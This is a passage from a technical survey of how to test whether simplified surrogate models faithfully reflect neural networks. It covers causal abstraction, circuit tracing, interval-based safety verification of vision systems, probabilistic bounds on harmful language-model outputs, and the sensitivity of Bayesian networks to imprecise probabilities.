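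To compare the quality of the scores, Du and colleagues used them to choose which word to attack. They replaced that word with a random synonym and counted how often the network's prediction changed.

| Task | Least robust word according to MARBLE | Random word | Most robust word according to MARBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| News titles | 20.1% | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| Toxic comments | 9.4% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
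| Film reviews | 3.8% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

With POPQORN's scores for the news titles, the rates were 14.9% for the least robust word and 10.0% for the most robust.

Here, unlike in the Liverpool work, rankings are judged by how the network itself responds, and MARBLE's rankings pass on all three tasks. But both the construction and the test used synonym replacements, so the result shows that the scores carry over to new sentences, but not whether they carry over to other kinds of change. POPQORN was at a disadvantage because it assumes that inputs vary continuously, which words do not. Du and colleagues also warn that 42 sentences may be too few for a reliable comparison.

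MARBLE could also miss a pair of replacements that change the output only when made together, because it perturbs one input element at a time. And because it perturbs words rather than hidden features, it cannot identify which internal feature matters most.

### Approximate causal abstraction

Perturbing a network and its surrogate reveals discrepancies between them, and someone has to decide whether those discrepancies are acceptable. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) provides a formal standard by relaxing the exact matching condition described earlier. In one of its examples, from climate science, researchers had reduced detailed maps of wind and sea temperature over the equatorial Pacific to one wind variable and one temperature variable, with one value of the temperature variable corresponding to El Niño. The smaller model's predictions of how wind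 affects temperature were useful but imperfect, which Beckers and colleagues consider normal for scientific models.

Their definition measures the distance between the two sides of that condition for every intervention in the agreed set and every starting condition, which for an image classifier would be an input image. The surrogate is an approximate abstraction with error α if the distance never exceeds α. Adding interventions to the set can increase the error but never reduce it.

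There are several versions for probabilistic models. One averages the distance over the starting conditions for each intervention, then takes the largest average. Another sets a threshold for errors large enough to matter and measures how often the error reaches it under the worst intervention. A safety engineer who can tolerate many small errors but few large ones would prefer the second.

In the running example, the surrogate's probabilities for C = 1, 0.73 and 0.24, are each off by 0.12 from the hypothetical network's 0.61 and 0.36. The response is the difference between the two probabilities, and the errors have opposite signs, so the surrogate's estimate of the response is off by 0.24. More generally, a surrogate whose probabilities are within α of the network's in every setting can be off by as much as 2α on a sensitivity. An analyst who wants sensitivities correct to within 0.1 should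 therefore ask for probabilities correct to within 0.05 in every setting.

One coarse perturbation can correspond to many detailed ones. Setting a room to 70°F could in principle mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average is right, although nobody using a thermostat intends that. Beckers and colleagues therefore introduce an intervention distribution, which states how likely each detailed change is given the coarse change, and they average the error over it. For feature A, one could give most weight to activation patterns that real images produce.

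Geiger and colleagues use a simpler measure, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of interchange interventions (the swaps between inputs described earlier) after which the network and the simpler model give the same output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines it as an average over every combination of inputs and notes that it coincides with an average-case form of approximate abstraction. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses it to assess hypotheses about the language model Alpaca, as does *MIB* (2025) to benchmark interpretability methods. If each number in the three-number addition example ran from 0 to 9, there would be 1,000 inputs and a million pairs to test for a single location, so researchers would usually test a sample. For a surrogate that gives probabilities, they would compare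 frequencies instead of single outputs.

An average like this can hide a concentrated failure. A surrogate with 95% accuracy might make errors at random, or it might be wrong every time in a class of cases that makes up 5% of the total. The worst-case measures would reveal the second pattern.

### Perturbing a language model and its replacement

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) compares responses in this way for a much larger surrogate, a replacement model built at Anthropic. Its features take numerical values and influence one another through weights rather than probability tables. Although the model is not probabilistic, it is relevant here because the researchers trained it on the activations of an undisturbed network and then tested whether it responded to disturbance as the network did.

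A typical language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of all the MLPs. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers, and only a small fraction of features are active at once. The largest transcoder for their 18-layer research model had 10 million features. When it replaced the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's in about half of the test cases. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted wrongly or very easily. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still gives about 50% for full replacement.

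To study a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction at each layer for the transcoder's errors and hold the attention patterns at their original values. This local replacement model reproduces every activation and output on that prompt exactly. Because the corrections guarantee this match however badly the transcoder represents the mechanism, the match is no evidence of the transcoder's accuracy, and perturbation is the only useful test.

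In one case study, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 36 + 59, and the replacement model suggested that separate features handle the final digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and 8 is the final digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but it gave 91. The results supported the separation into two pathways, but the prediction of the final digit was right in only one of the two tests.

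For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts, switched off each feature in the replacement model's graph of influences, and measured the effect on later features in the language model. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is good evidence that the graph can be used to identify the more influential features. But the comparison ignored whether effects were positive or negative, so it did not test the predicted direction.

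They also applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the language model and compared the resulting changes layer by layer. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. On the usual normalisation, a prediction with a cosine of 0.8 and the best possible size would have an error of 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, so most of the early error came from direction. The discrepancies compounded over further layers, and the predicted sizes became much less accurate than the directions. The researchers suspect this is because the local replacement model holds fixed a rescaling step that the language model recalculates.

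Larger transcoders reproduced the network's unperturbed activations better, but their responses to perturbation were, if anything, slightly less faithful. This is evidence against relying on a better fit to make a surrogate's responses match the network's.

Even the favourable results should be discounted somewhat. The researchers kept attention patterns fixed in both models, which excludes any effect that works by changing what the model attends to. They also point out that a feature's direct effect on the next feature will almost certainly match, because both models calculate it with the same weights, so the real test is whether the knock-on effects match. In the case studies, they usually chose the layer where a perturbation had the greatest effect, and they often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values to change the output.

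Two studies from 2026 add to the doubts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small logical network whose true steps are known. The transcoder rewrote a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations. In the running example, this would be like replacing A → B → C with A → B and A → C. The two would give the same outputs, but setting B on its own would change C in the network and not in the replacement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examines first-order responses, meaning how much each output of a layer changes for a tiny change in each input. On the late layers of Gemma 3 language models, six transcoders matched the original responses less closely than a much simpler approximation that keeps a few of the layer's own neurons, with a gap of 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity.

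Training the surrogate on the network's responses may help. When Olah penalized mismatched first-order responses, the spurious feature in the absolute-value example disappeared, although some other features remained slightly distorted. MARBLE follows the same principle, and in both cases a surrogate trained on one kind of perturbation needs testing on another.

### Cost, choice and unnatural states

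Checking a surrogate means running the network, which the surrogate is meant to avoid, but the check often takes only a modest amount of computation. In the running example, 100 runs with A set to 1 and 100 with A set to 0 would measure the response with a standard error of about 0.07, enough to tell 0.25 from 0.49. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) tested simplified versions of a digit classifier by swapping internal values between images. For the best version, 64 runs were enough to establish with 95% confidence that its predictions agreed with the original's at least 90% of the time. A more conservative statistical method needed 1,141 runs. Building the surrogate can take far more computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for a language model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on a high-end processor.

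The complaint is stronger for combinations of features. A nine-feature surrogate with five intervals per feature, like some of those from Liverpool, has 45 ways to set a single feature. If the analyst can set any number of features together, there are more than ten million ways. Nobody will test them all, so the check covers only a sample of perturbations, and its result depends on which ones are chosen.

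Choosing which interventions to test is a harder problem than the computation they require. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) observes that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to evaluate. Asiaee's experiments show that results can depend so much on this choice that reporting only one would mislead. One simplified classifier kept the 256 of 512 hidden units whose activations varied most across images. It agreed with the original classifier 99.0% of the time when each of these units had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

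Asiaee recommends specifying the distribution of perturbations in advance and reporting results for both weak and strong ones. A tester can also concentrate on perturbations that seem likely to cause failures, then reweight the results so that the overall figure still refers to the original distribution. In these experiments, the targeted approach was better for finding failures than for confirming high agreement. In the same experiments, when only 64 units were kept, choosing the most variable ones gave 63.3% agreement under mild swaps, compared with 92.9% for a method that merged units using learned formulas. The Liverpool surrogates keep far fewer features and usually choose them by a related criterion, so there is little reason to assume high response agreement for them.

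A third difficulty is that perturbations can put a network into states that no real input would produce. If an analyst sets A by adding a large number to some activations, the later layers receive a pattern unlike anything in training, and their response may be poor evidence of how the network normally works. This could partly explain the fall from 99.0% to 68.9%, since swapping half the units between two images creates a combination of activations that neither image would produce.

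Interchange interventions reduce the problem of unnatural internal states because each value they insert comes from a real input, although the combination may still be unusual. Ameisen and colleagues tried three kinds of perturbation and considered changes to earlier features more natural than random changes or changes in the directions to which the transcoder is most sensitive. MARBLE replaces words with other words, which avoids unnatural internal states almost entirely but cannot isolate a hidden feature. Some unnatural perturbations may be worth keeping, because adversarial inputs can produce unusual combinations of features. An analyst worried about attacks has reason to know how the network behaves in those states, while one explaining its everyday decisions can give them little weight.

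A perturbation check is not circular if the analyst measures the effect in the network rather than in its substitute. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a philosophical critique of such substitutes, argues that matching outputs cannot distinguish two mechanisms that behave alike. But it accepts that measuring a manipulation's effect in the original model keeps the check partly independent of the substitute, because a substitute that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear. A sample of such checks supports a claim only about perturbations of the kind sampled, and assurance about every perturbation in a given range requires a guaranteed bound.

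## The view that only guaranteed bounds should be relied on

If a surrogate puts the probability that an aircraft leaves the taxiway at 1%, but the true figure could be 5%, the estimate is a poor basis for letting the aircraft move. On the strictest view, a safety claim needs an interval that contains the true value, either with certainty or with a stated confidence, and the analyst should base decisions on its worse end. Much of the work behind this view concerns closed loops, in which a network's output affects its later inputs.

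### A closed loop with estimated probabilities

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the plane's heading and its distance from the line from a camera image. A controller then steers the plane straight, left or right, and the plane's new position determines the next image. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

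Nobody can enumerate every image the camera might take, so the researchers replaced the camera and the network with probability tables. For each true position or heading, a table gives the probability of each estimate. They filled the tables by counting over 11,108 labelled images. These are the results for heading:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
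| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

The tables, combined with simple rules for the controller and the plane's movement, define a Markov chain. A program called a model checker then calculates the probability that the plane will become unsafe within a set number of steps.

The first two decisions can be worked through by hand. The plane starts on the line, heading straight. There is a 27% chance that the estimates make the controller turn right, mostly because TaxiNet wrongly estimates that the plane is heading left. After that turn, the plane is to the right of the line and heading right, and another right turn would break the heading limit. The probability of that second mistake, from the tables, is 3.7%. The chance of both mistakes is therefore about 1%, and the same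 sequence to the left adds almost nothing.

For their calculation, Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that their images are independent samples from the conditions the plane will meet, and that those conditions never change. For simplicity, they also treat errors in position and heading as independent. The chain makes a new draw from the tables at every step, so if a shadow causes TaxiNet to err on ten images in a row, the chain treats these as ten unrelated errors.

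Even if all this holds, the table entries are only estimates. None of the 2,101 images with a leftward heading produced a rightward estimate, so the chain gives that mistake a probability of zero. If the true rate were 0.1%, a sample of this size would contain no examples about 12% of the time. When the plane also appears to be on the line, the controller responds to this mistake by turning further left, which immediately breaks the heading limit.

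The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but they ignored transitions that never occurred in the data. Two hours was also not enough to compute the intervals beyond a horizon of 4, while a plain estimate with a horizon of 30 took less than a tenth of a second. The researchers left a comparison with hardware simulations to future work.

### Replacing estimates with intervals

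Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, set out to repair this kind of surrogate. Their example is a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes only when its vision network detects the obstacle. They identify two errors in a table of detection probabilities. The sample may be unrepresentative by chance, and a single entry covers a range of distances over which the true probability varies. Their method has three steps:

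1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, and count how often the network detects the obstacle in each.
2. Replace each bin's estimate with a confidence interval, and divide the allowed error equally among the bins. For 95% confidence overall with ten bins, each interval may have only a 0.5% chance of missing the bin's true average.
3. Widen each interval at both ends to allow for variation within the bin. To judge how much is needed, fit a smooth S-shaped curve (a logistic regression) to all the data and take the difference between its highest and lowest values in the bin.

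One of their tests used an artificial detector whose true probability follows such a curve, falling from 62% at 30 metres to 50% at 35 and 38% at 40. The interval for a bin from 30 to 40 metres therefore needs widening by about 0.24 at each end, so even with unlimited data it would run from about 0.26 to 0.74. Intervals for one-metre bins need widening by only 0.025, but each bin holds about a tenth as much data, which makes its confidence interval roughly three times as wide before widening.

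The proof of the theorem starts with a single bin, whose average detection probability lies between its lowest and highest. If the confidence interval contains the average, and the widening is at least as large as the gap between lowest and highest, the widened interval must contain every detection probability in the bin. The chance that at least one of ten confidence intervals misses its bin's average is at most the sum of their separate chances, 10 × 0.5% = 5%, even if the misses are related. When none misses, the real system is among the systems that the widened intervals allow. The model checker finds the lowest and highest safety probabilities among these, so the real system's safety probability lies between them.

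This proof requires a model of the car's controller and motion that allows everything the real ones can do. It also requires the fitted curve to vary at least as much as the true detection probability in every bin. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this largely held in their case studies, and they leave the theory to later work. So the guarantee depends on a surrogate, the fitted curve, which could be wrong. If the detection probability fell sharply at one distance, perhaps because the obstacle blended into the background, a smooth curve might understate the drop.

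They compared the bounds with results from CARLA, a driving simulator. To build the models, they recorded 181,000 detection results in 500 runs at a constant 6 metres per second. They then tested the braking system in 500 runs that started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of them, which puts the true probability of safety between 30% and 38%, with 95% confidence.

| How the model sets detection probabilities | Did its safety range contain the simulated value? |
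|---|---|
| Plain estimates | Never |
| Confidence intervals without widening | Only with small bins |
| Confidence intervals of the fitted curve | Not with small bins |
| Confidence intervals with widening | With every bin width |

Plain estimates also give a range, because the model of the car's motion leaves some outcomes open. Their failure is the best evidence for the strict view. Overestimating safety would mean approving a braking system that crashes in two runs out of three, and Cleaveland and colleagues warn that models of this kind can lead to such false approvals. The full method's success is encouraging, but the comparison covers only one starting distance and speed. The confidence intervals also treat each image as an independent observation, although each run supplied about 360 images.

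### Checking the intervals in a new environment

An interval model built from one set of conditions may not describe another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, therefore add a step that uses data from the place where the system will operate. For each state, they start with a uniform belief about the probabilities of the network's estimates, update it with the new data, and calculate how much of the updated belief falls inside the original intervals. If the original interval is 0.10 to 0.20, most of the belief will fall inside it when the new data point to 0.15, and almost none will when they point to 0.40.

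The resulting guarantee is that, with a certain confidence, the original model covers the new environment, and that if it does, the system is safe with at least a certain probability.

In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a target whose position it could estimate only roughly. The interval model put the probability of success between 58% and 100%, and in the original environment the agent succeeded in every recorded run. When the researchers added a constant bias to its estimates, success fell to 50.5% at the smallest reported bias and 2.5% at the largest. The success rate was below the supposedly guaranteed 58% in all ten biased environments, so even the lower bound was too optimistic once conditions changed. The validation step detected the problem in all ten, giving a confidence of zero, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 in the original environment.

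This test was easy, however, because Peper and colleagues counted an environment as changed only when its success rate clearly lay outside the model's range, and excluded smaller biases as inconclusive.

The confidence figure is also a problem because it is the median over all states. Half the states may have a lower confidence, and one badly modelled state can be enough to cause a crash. Suppose 100 states matter and 50 of them have a confidence of at most 0.78. Because the method updates each state's belief separately, the probability that the intervals cover all 100 is at most 0.78⁵⁰, or about four in a million. The researchers chose the median because states with little data make the minimum unstable. The median is useful as a warning, but their theorem requires the model to cover the whole system.

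### Surrogates within a known distance

Another approach keeps the surrogate's point estimates and bounds their error. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, define a δ-surrogate as a model whose prediction is never more than δ from the original system's value:

|original(θ) − surrogate(θ)| ≤ δ for every θ in the agreed range.

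Here θ stands for the conditions of a run, such as a vehicle's starting position and speed. The value is usually the margin by which the run meets a requirement. For example, if a car must stop at least 5 metres from an obstacle and stops 7 metres away, the margin is 2 metres. For a neural network, θ could be an input image and the value could be the probability the network gives to a label.

Such a surrogate is hard to obtain, so Fan and colleagues also define a probabilistic version, in which the error is at most δ with probability at least 1 − ε when θ comes from a stated distribution. They find δ by conformal inference. With 200 simulations, they would fit the surrogate to 100 and measure its errors on the other 100. For 95% coverage, δ is the 96th smallest of those errors. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 101 possible ranks among them, so it is no larger than δ with probability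 at least 96/101, just over 95%. The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the surrogate, although a bad surrogate gets a large δ.

The coverage is an average over the distribution, so it can hide failures concentrated in one part of it, as interchange intervention accuracy can. Fan and colleagues reduce this risk by splitting the range into smaller regions and calibrating each one separately. For a simulated car that must build up momentum to climb a hill, they divided the starting conditions into 364 regions, ran 100 simulations in each, and classed 88.7% of the area as safe. In a safe region, a randomly chosen start succeeds with probability at least 95%, so some starts there may still fail.

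### Language models without a surrogate

A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this to bound the chance of a harmful response to a given prompt without any surrogate. The method treats the possible responses as a tree that branches at each token, explores part of it, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. Unexplored branches can only increase the total, so the sum is a guaranteed lower bound.

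To find harmful branches quickly, they compare the model's activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, and favour branches whose activations point in the harmful direction. Like a surrogate, this direction is a simplified guess about how the model works. But they use it only to choose where to search, so if the guess is poor, the bound will be weak but still true.

One experiment tested Llama 3.2 3B with a request for the ingredients of an explosive and a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. A tree search showed that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 5.2%. The lower bound proves that the model can give a harmful answer, but calling the model safe requires an upper bound, which here still came from sampling.

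The guarantee also depends on the definition of harm. Most of the experiments defined it with short lists of forbidden words. For a question about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, one forbidden word was the name of a general-purpose networking package, so a response that mentioned the package counted as harmful even if it first gave a warning about the law.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute upper and lower bounds from the same kind of tree. If the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 90% and the unacceptable ones 4%, the remaining 6% could go either way, so the chance of an unacceptable answer is between 4% and 10%. Their program always expands the most probable unfinished response, and they prove that no other order needs fewer runs of the model to resolve every response above a given probability. On five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters,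 it certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling method with the same budget.

A surrogate can share this kind of guarantee if it is built directly from the model's probabilities. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, construct a Markov chain in which each state is the text generated so far. They copy the probabilities from the model and send every token below 0.5% to a single "low probability" state. Further states collect invalid sequences and those that run too long. For any property of completed outputs, they prove that

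chain's probability ≤ model's probability ≤ chain's probability + diverted probability.

The same researchers' earlier tool, described in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), also truncated the tree, but its results applied only to the truncated process. The newer theorem works because the chain keeps each sequence separate and records all the probability it leaves out. The same accounting is impossible for the chains in *LUNA* because they merge many activations into one state.

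Spieker and colleagues applied the method to a small model that plans manufacturing steps. One version had 100% accuracy on its test set when it always chose the most likely next step, yet it gave more than 9% of its probability to plans that this rule would never select.

### From bounds on values to bounds on sensitivities

All these guarantees concern a single value, such as the probability of failure in one setting. A sensitivity is a difference between two values, and its bounds are much weaker.

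Suppose a network's failure probability is between 0.10 and 0.20 before a perturbation and between 0.15 and 0.30 after it. The smallest possible effect combines the lowest value after with the highest before, 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05. The largest is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. So the effect lies anywhere in [−0.05, 0.20]. Both ends of the interval rose, yet the perturbation may have made the network safer. In general, if the value lies in [L₁, U₁] before and [L₂, U₂] after,

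L₂ − U₁ ≤ effect ≤ U₂ − L₁.

The width of the new interval is the sum of the two old widths, here 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. To prove that a perturbation increases the risk, the analyst needs L₂ to be greater than U₁. If each original interval has 95% confidence, the pair is sure of only 90%. Ranking two features is harder still, because it compares two effects and therefore involves up to four intervals. (How far an answer moves when one entry in a surrogate's table changes is a separate calculation, which the next section covers.)

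Subtracting the intervals can also lose information. Suppose the failure probability is between 0.10 and 0.20, and a perturbation always raises it by exactly 0.05. The bounds before and after the perturbation are [0.10, 0.20] and [0.15, 0.25]. Subtracting them gives an effect between −0.05 and 0.15, even though the effect is known to be 0.05.

The remedy is to bound the effect directly, for example by running the network on the same 1,000 images with and without the perturbation. If the perturbation causes 60 new failures and prevents 10, its estimated effect on the failure rate is 0.05, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.034 to 0.066. The interval is narrow because images that gave the same result both times add nothing to the difference.

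Conformal inference can be adapted in the same way. The analyst would calibrate the surrogate's responses rather than its predictions, by measuring how far they differ from the network's responses on 100 inputs not used for fitting and taking the 96th smallest error as δ. Separate 95% bounds of δ on the predictions before and after the perturbation would allow an error of 2δ in the response, and the confidence would fall to 90%. Either method requires running the perturbed network, so the strict view still requires the experiments that the previous section recommended, and more of them, as well as a stated error at the end.

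### Objections and replies

Critics can say that guaranteed intervals are often too wide to use. Peper and colleagues' interval of 58% to 100% is correct for an agent that almost never failed, but it would not persuade anyone to deploy that agent. The width can also reflect the analyst's choices more than the system's behaviour. When Peper and colleagues changed the size of the squares into which they divided the agent's space, the guaranteed minimum rose from 3.6% with sides of 1.0 to 69.5% at 0.75 and 99.98% at 0.5. The 3.6% minimum is correct, but someone who saw only that figure would learn almost nothing.

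Defenders reply that a wide interval correctly reflects weak evidence, and that more work can narrow it. With the tree-based methods, for example, each further run of the model can only tighten the bounds. Narrowing is harder when every state needs its own data. Although the agent moved in only two dimensions, the researchers collected 200 estimates for each of 576 squares. The reply is convincing when someone has to certify a system, but less convincing when an analyst has to choose which of nine features to test next. Nine overlapping intervals don't rank the features, so even a rough estimate would be more helpful.

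A more serious objection is that errors at different time steps may depend on each other. Suppose a car's network misses an obstacle in 10% of images, and the car crashes if it misses ten in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is one in ten billion. If they all come from glare that lasts for the whole approach, it is one in ten. An interval of 5% to 15% around the miss rate does not help, because even a 15% rate gives only about six in a billion under independence. The theorem of Cleaveland and colleagues is open to this objection because it assumes that the detection probability depends only on the car's current state and not on whether the network has just missed.

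There is good reason to expect errors to be dependent. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) argues that overestimates of distance at neighbouring moments tend to occur together, and that a safety argument should assume this unless strong evidence shows otherwise. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short, so the miss rate alone does not determine the risk. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception system is safe, requires an explicit formula linking errors in single images to dangerous sequences of errors.

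One reply is to bound the error at every time step and divide the allowed failure probability among the steps, as Cleaveland and colleagues did with bins. This works under any form of dependence, but it requires a lot of data. For 100 steps and 95% confidence overall, the bound at each step may fail only 0.05% of the time, so conformal inference needs at least 1,999 calibration runs. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes calibrating a bound on whole runs instead. Each run counts as one observation, so dependence within a run doesn't invalidate the bound, and the CARLA dataset contains 500 observations rather than 181,000. Both approaches give bounds for runs of a fixed length. A later section covers how errors grow as runs get longer.

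The remaining difficulty is that conditions can change, and the replies all replace the assumption that they won't with a weaker one. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) calibrates a surrogate on simulated runs and enlarges its error bound to cover real ones, provided that the real distribution is within a specified distance of the simulated one. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the operating conditions into scenarios and bounds the error probability for any sequence of them. It assumes that the current scenario and the system's discretised state completely determine how the network's estimates vary. Somebody still has to justify the distance or the list of scenarios, and checks like those of Peper and colleagues can test that choice only against conditions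 that have already occurred.

For sensitivities this difficulty is unavoidable, because a deliberate perturbation is itself a change of conditions, so the calibration data must include perturbed runs.

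## How far one wrong probability can move an answer

Every entry in a surrogate's tables is an estimate, and some of the estimates rest on very few images. The permissive view needs the resulting errors to be harmless. If an answer barely moves when an entry is off by 0.05, rough tables will do, but if it can jump, even a surrogate with the right arrows may mislead. Researchers who build Bayesian networks for medical diagnosis have argued about this since 1990, and their experiments point both ways. The mathematics of a single entry explains much of the disagreement. (Several of their papers carry the dates of online copies, 2012 or 2013, but first appeared between 1991 and 2005.)

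### Experiments with noisy tables

The main evidence for tolerance comes from Bayesian networks, then often called belief networks, that diagnose liver and bile disease. In *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996) tested these networks by changing the rule that turns rough frequency ratings into probabilities, adding random noise, reducing four-level variables (absent, mild, moderate or severe) to two levels, and trying patients with diseases the networks left out. The reduction to two levels had no significant effect, and the other changes lowered diagnostic performance only modestly.

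*Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 2013) describes the noise experiment in detail. The experiment used three Bayesian networks, with 42, 146 and 245 variables, and altered one kind of probability at a time: the chance that a disease causes a finding, the chance that a finding appears without any cause in the model, or the prevalence of a disease. It added noise to the log-odds, the base-10 logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, which keeps every altered probability between 0 and 1. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 3. Even at the lowest level, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by 10, so a probability of 0.8, which has odds of 4, becomes 0.98 or 0.29.

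Ten random versions of each combination, plus the three originals, made 273 Bayesian networks, and the researchers ran 291,200 tests on them. The simulated patients came from the full, unaltered network. The networks received evidence in five stages, from the symptoms a patient would volunteer to biopsy results. The score was the average probability a network assigned to the true status of each disease, present or absent. More noise lowered the score, but by surprisingly little for errors of this size. Noise in the links between diseases and findings did the most harm, because it made the networks miss diseases that were present.

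### Why diagnosis is forgiving

An error in one probability moves a diagnosis less when the diagnosis is close to 0 or 1, as it usually is with plenty of evidence. After all five stages, the models without noise gave the truth an average probability of 0.978. If the odds of a disease are 1,000 to 1, dividing them by 10 lowers its probability only from 0.999 to 0.990, whereas the same error at even odds would lower it from 0.50 to 0.09. Having many findings also helps because, when they are independent given the disease, each adds its own amount to the disease's log-odds, so errors in different entries can partly cancel.

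Because the score is an average, it can also hide errors that matter to someone who reads a single answer off a surrogate. Henrion and colleagues compare two hypothetical systems for patients whose true probability of disease is 0.7. One always reports 0.7, while the other reports 1.0 for a random half of the patients and 0.4 for the rest. Both score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average (the paper prints 0.56), although the second system gives every patient a wrong probability.

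In *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, Kipersztok and Wang (2001) also criticise this measure and argue that comparisons are valid only while the noise distribution has a single peak. At a standard deviation of 1 or more, the distribution has two peaks, near 0 and near 1, so no noise level in the experiment above meets this condition. They examined three Bayesian networks for diagnosing faults in aircraft systems and found some more sensitive than earlier work had suggested.

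In *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, Onisko and Druzdzel used real patient records to count how often the most probable diagnosis was correct. Their main model, Hepar II, has 70 variables and 2,139 probabilities. When noise was added to these probabilities, accuracy barely changed until the standard deviation reached about 0.2, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.6. Beyond that, accuracy declined. Noise that pulled probabilities towards the middle reduced accuracy more than symmetric noise did, and noise that pushed them towards 0 and 1 reduced it less.

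An earlier dispute concerned Pathfinder, a Bayesian network that diagnoses 63 diseases of the lymph system. In 1990 its testers reported that slight noise ruined its performance. A year later, Ng and Abramson (2013), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, withdrew that conclusion. They had originally added noise directly to the probabilities, including zeros and ones. In the new study they added it to the log-odds and left the zeros and ones unchanged. Without noise, Pathfinder diagnosed 98.3% of 60 textbook cases correctly.

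| Standard deviation of noise | Correct, noise added to probabilities | Correct, noise added to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 78.0% | 96.0% |
| 0.1 | 61.0% | 96.3% |
| 0.25 | 36.7% | 90.3% |

The contrast between the rows is smaller than it looks, because Ng and Abramson used natural logarithms, so log-odds noise of 0.1 moves a probability of 0.5 by only about 0.025. For entries near 0.5, the fair comparison is between 78.0% and 96.3%. That gap is still large, and it must come mainly from entries away from 0.5, including the zeros and ones. The tolerant side is therefore right about many entries, but not the extreme ones.

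### An answer as a function of one entry

A typical question for a Bayesian network is how probable y is, given evidence e. The answer is P(y and e) divided by P(e). Both are sums of scenario probabilities, and each scenario's probability is the product of one entry from each table.

Suppose the analyst changes one entry, t. Its row must still add up to 1, so the usual practice is to rescale the rest of the row in proportion. If a row contains 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the 0.6 rises to 0.8, the others fall to 0.15 and 0.05. Every other entry in the row is then a fixed multiple of 1 − t. A scenario's product contains t once, or a multiple of 1 − t once, or neither, but never t². Both sums are therefore straight-line functions of t, and

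answer = (c₁t + c₂) / (c₃t + c₄),

where the constants depend on the entries that stay fixed. This is the sensitivity function of the answer with respect to t.

The fire-alarm model gives a simple case. Suppose there is smoke but nobody has reported people leaving, and the question is whether there is a fire. Let t be the probability of smoke without a fire, currently 0.01. The scenarios with a fire don't involve t. Their total is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.3517 = 0.003165, where 0.3517 is the chance of no report when there is a fire. The scenarios without a fire add up to 0.99 × t × 0.978, or about 0.968t. So

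P(fire, given the evidence) = 0.003165 / (0.968t + 0.003165).

At t = 0.01 the answer is 0.25. Lowering t to 0.003 raises the answer to just over 0.50, because smoke is less likely to have an innocent cause.

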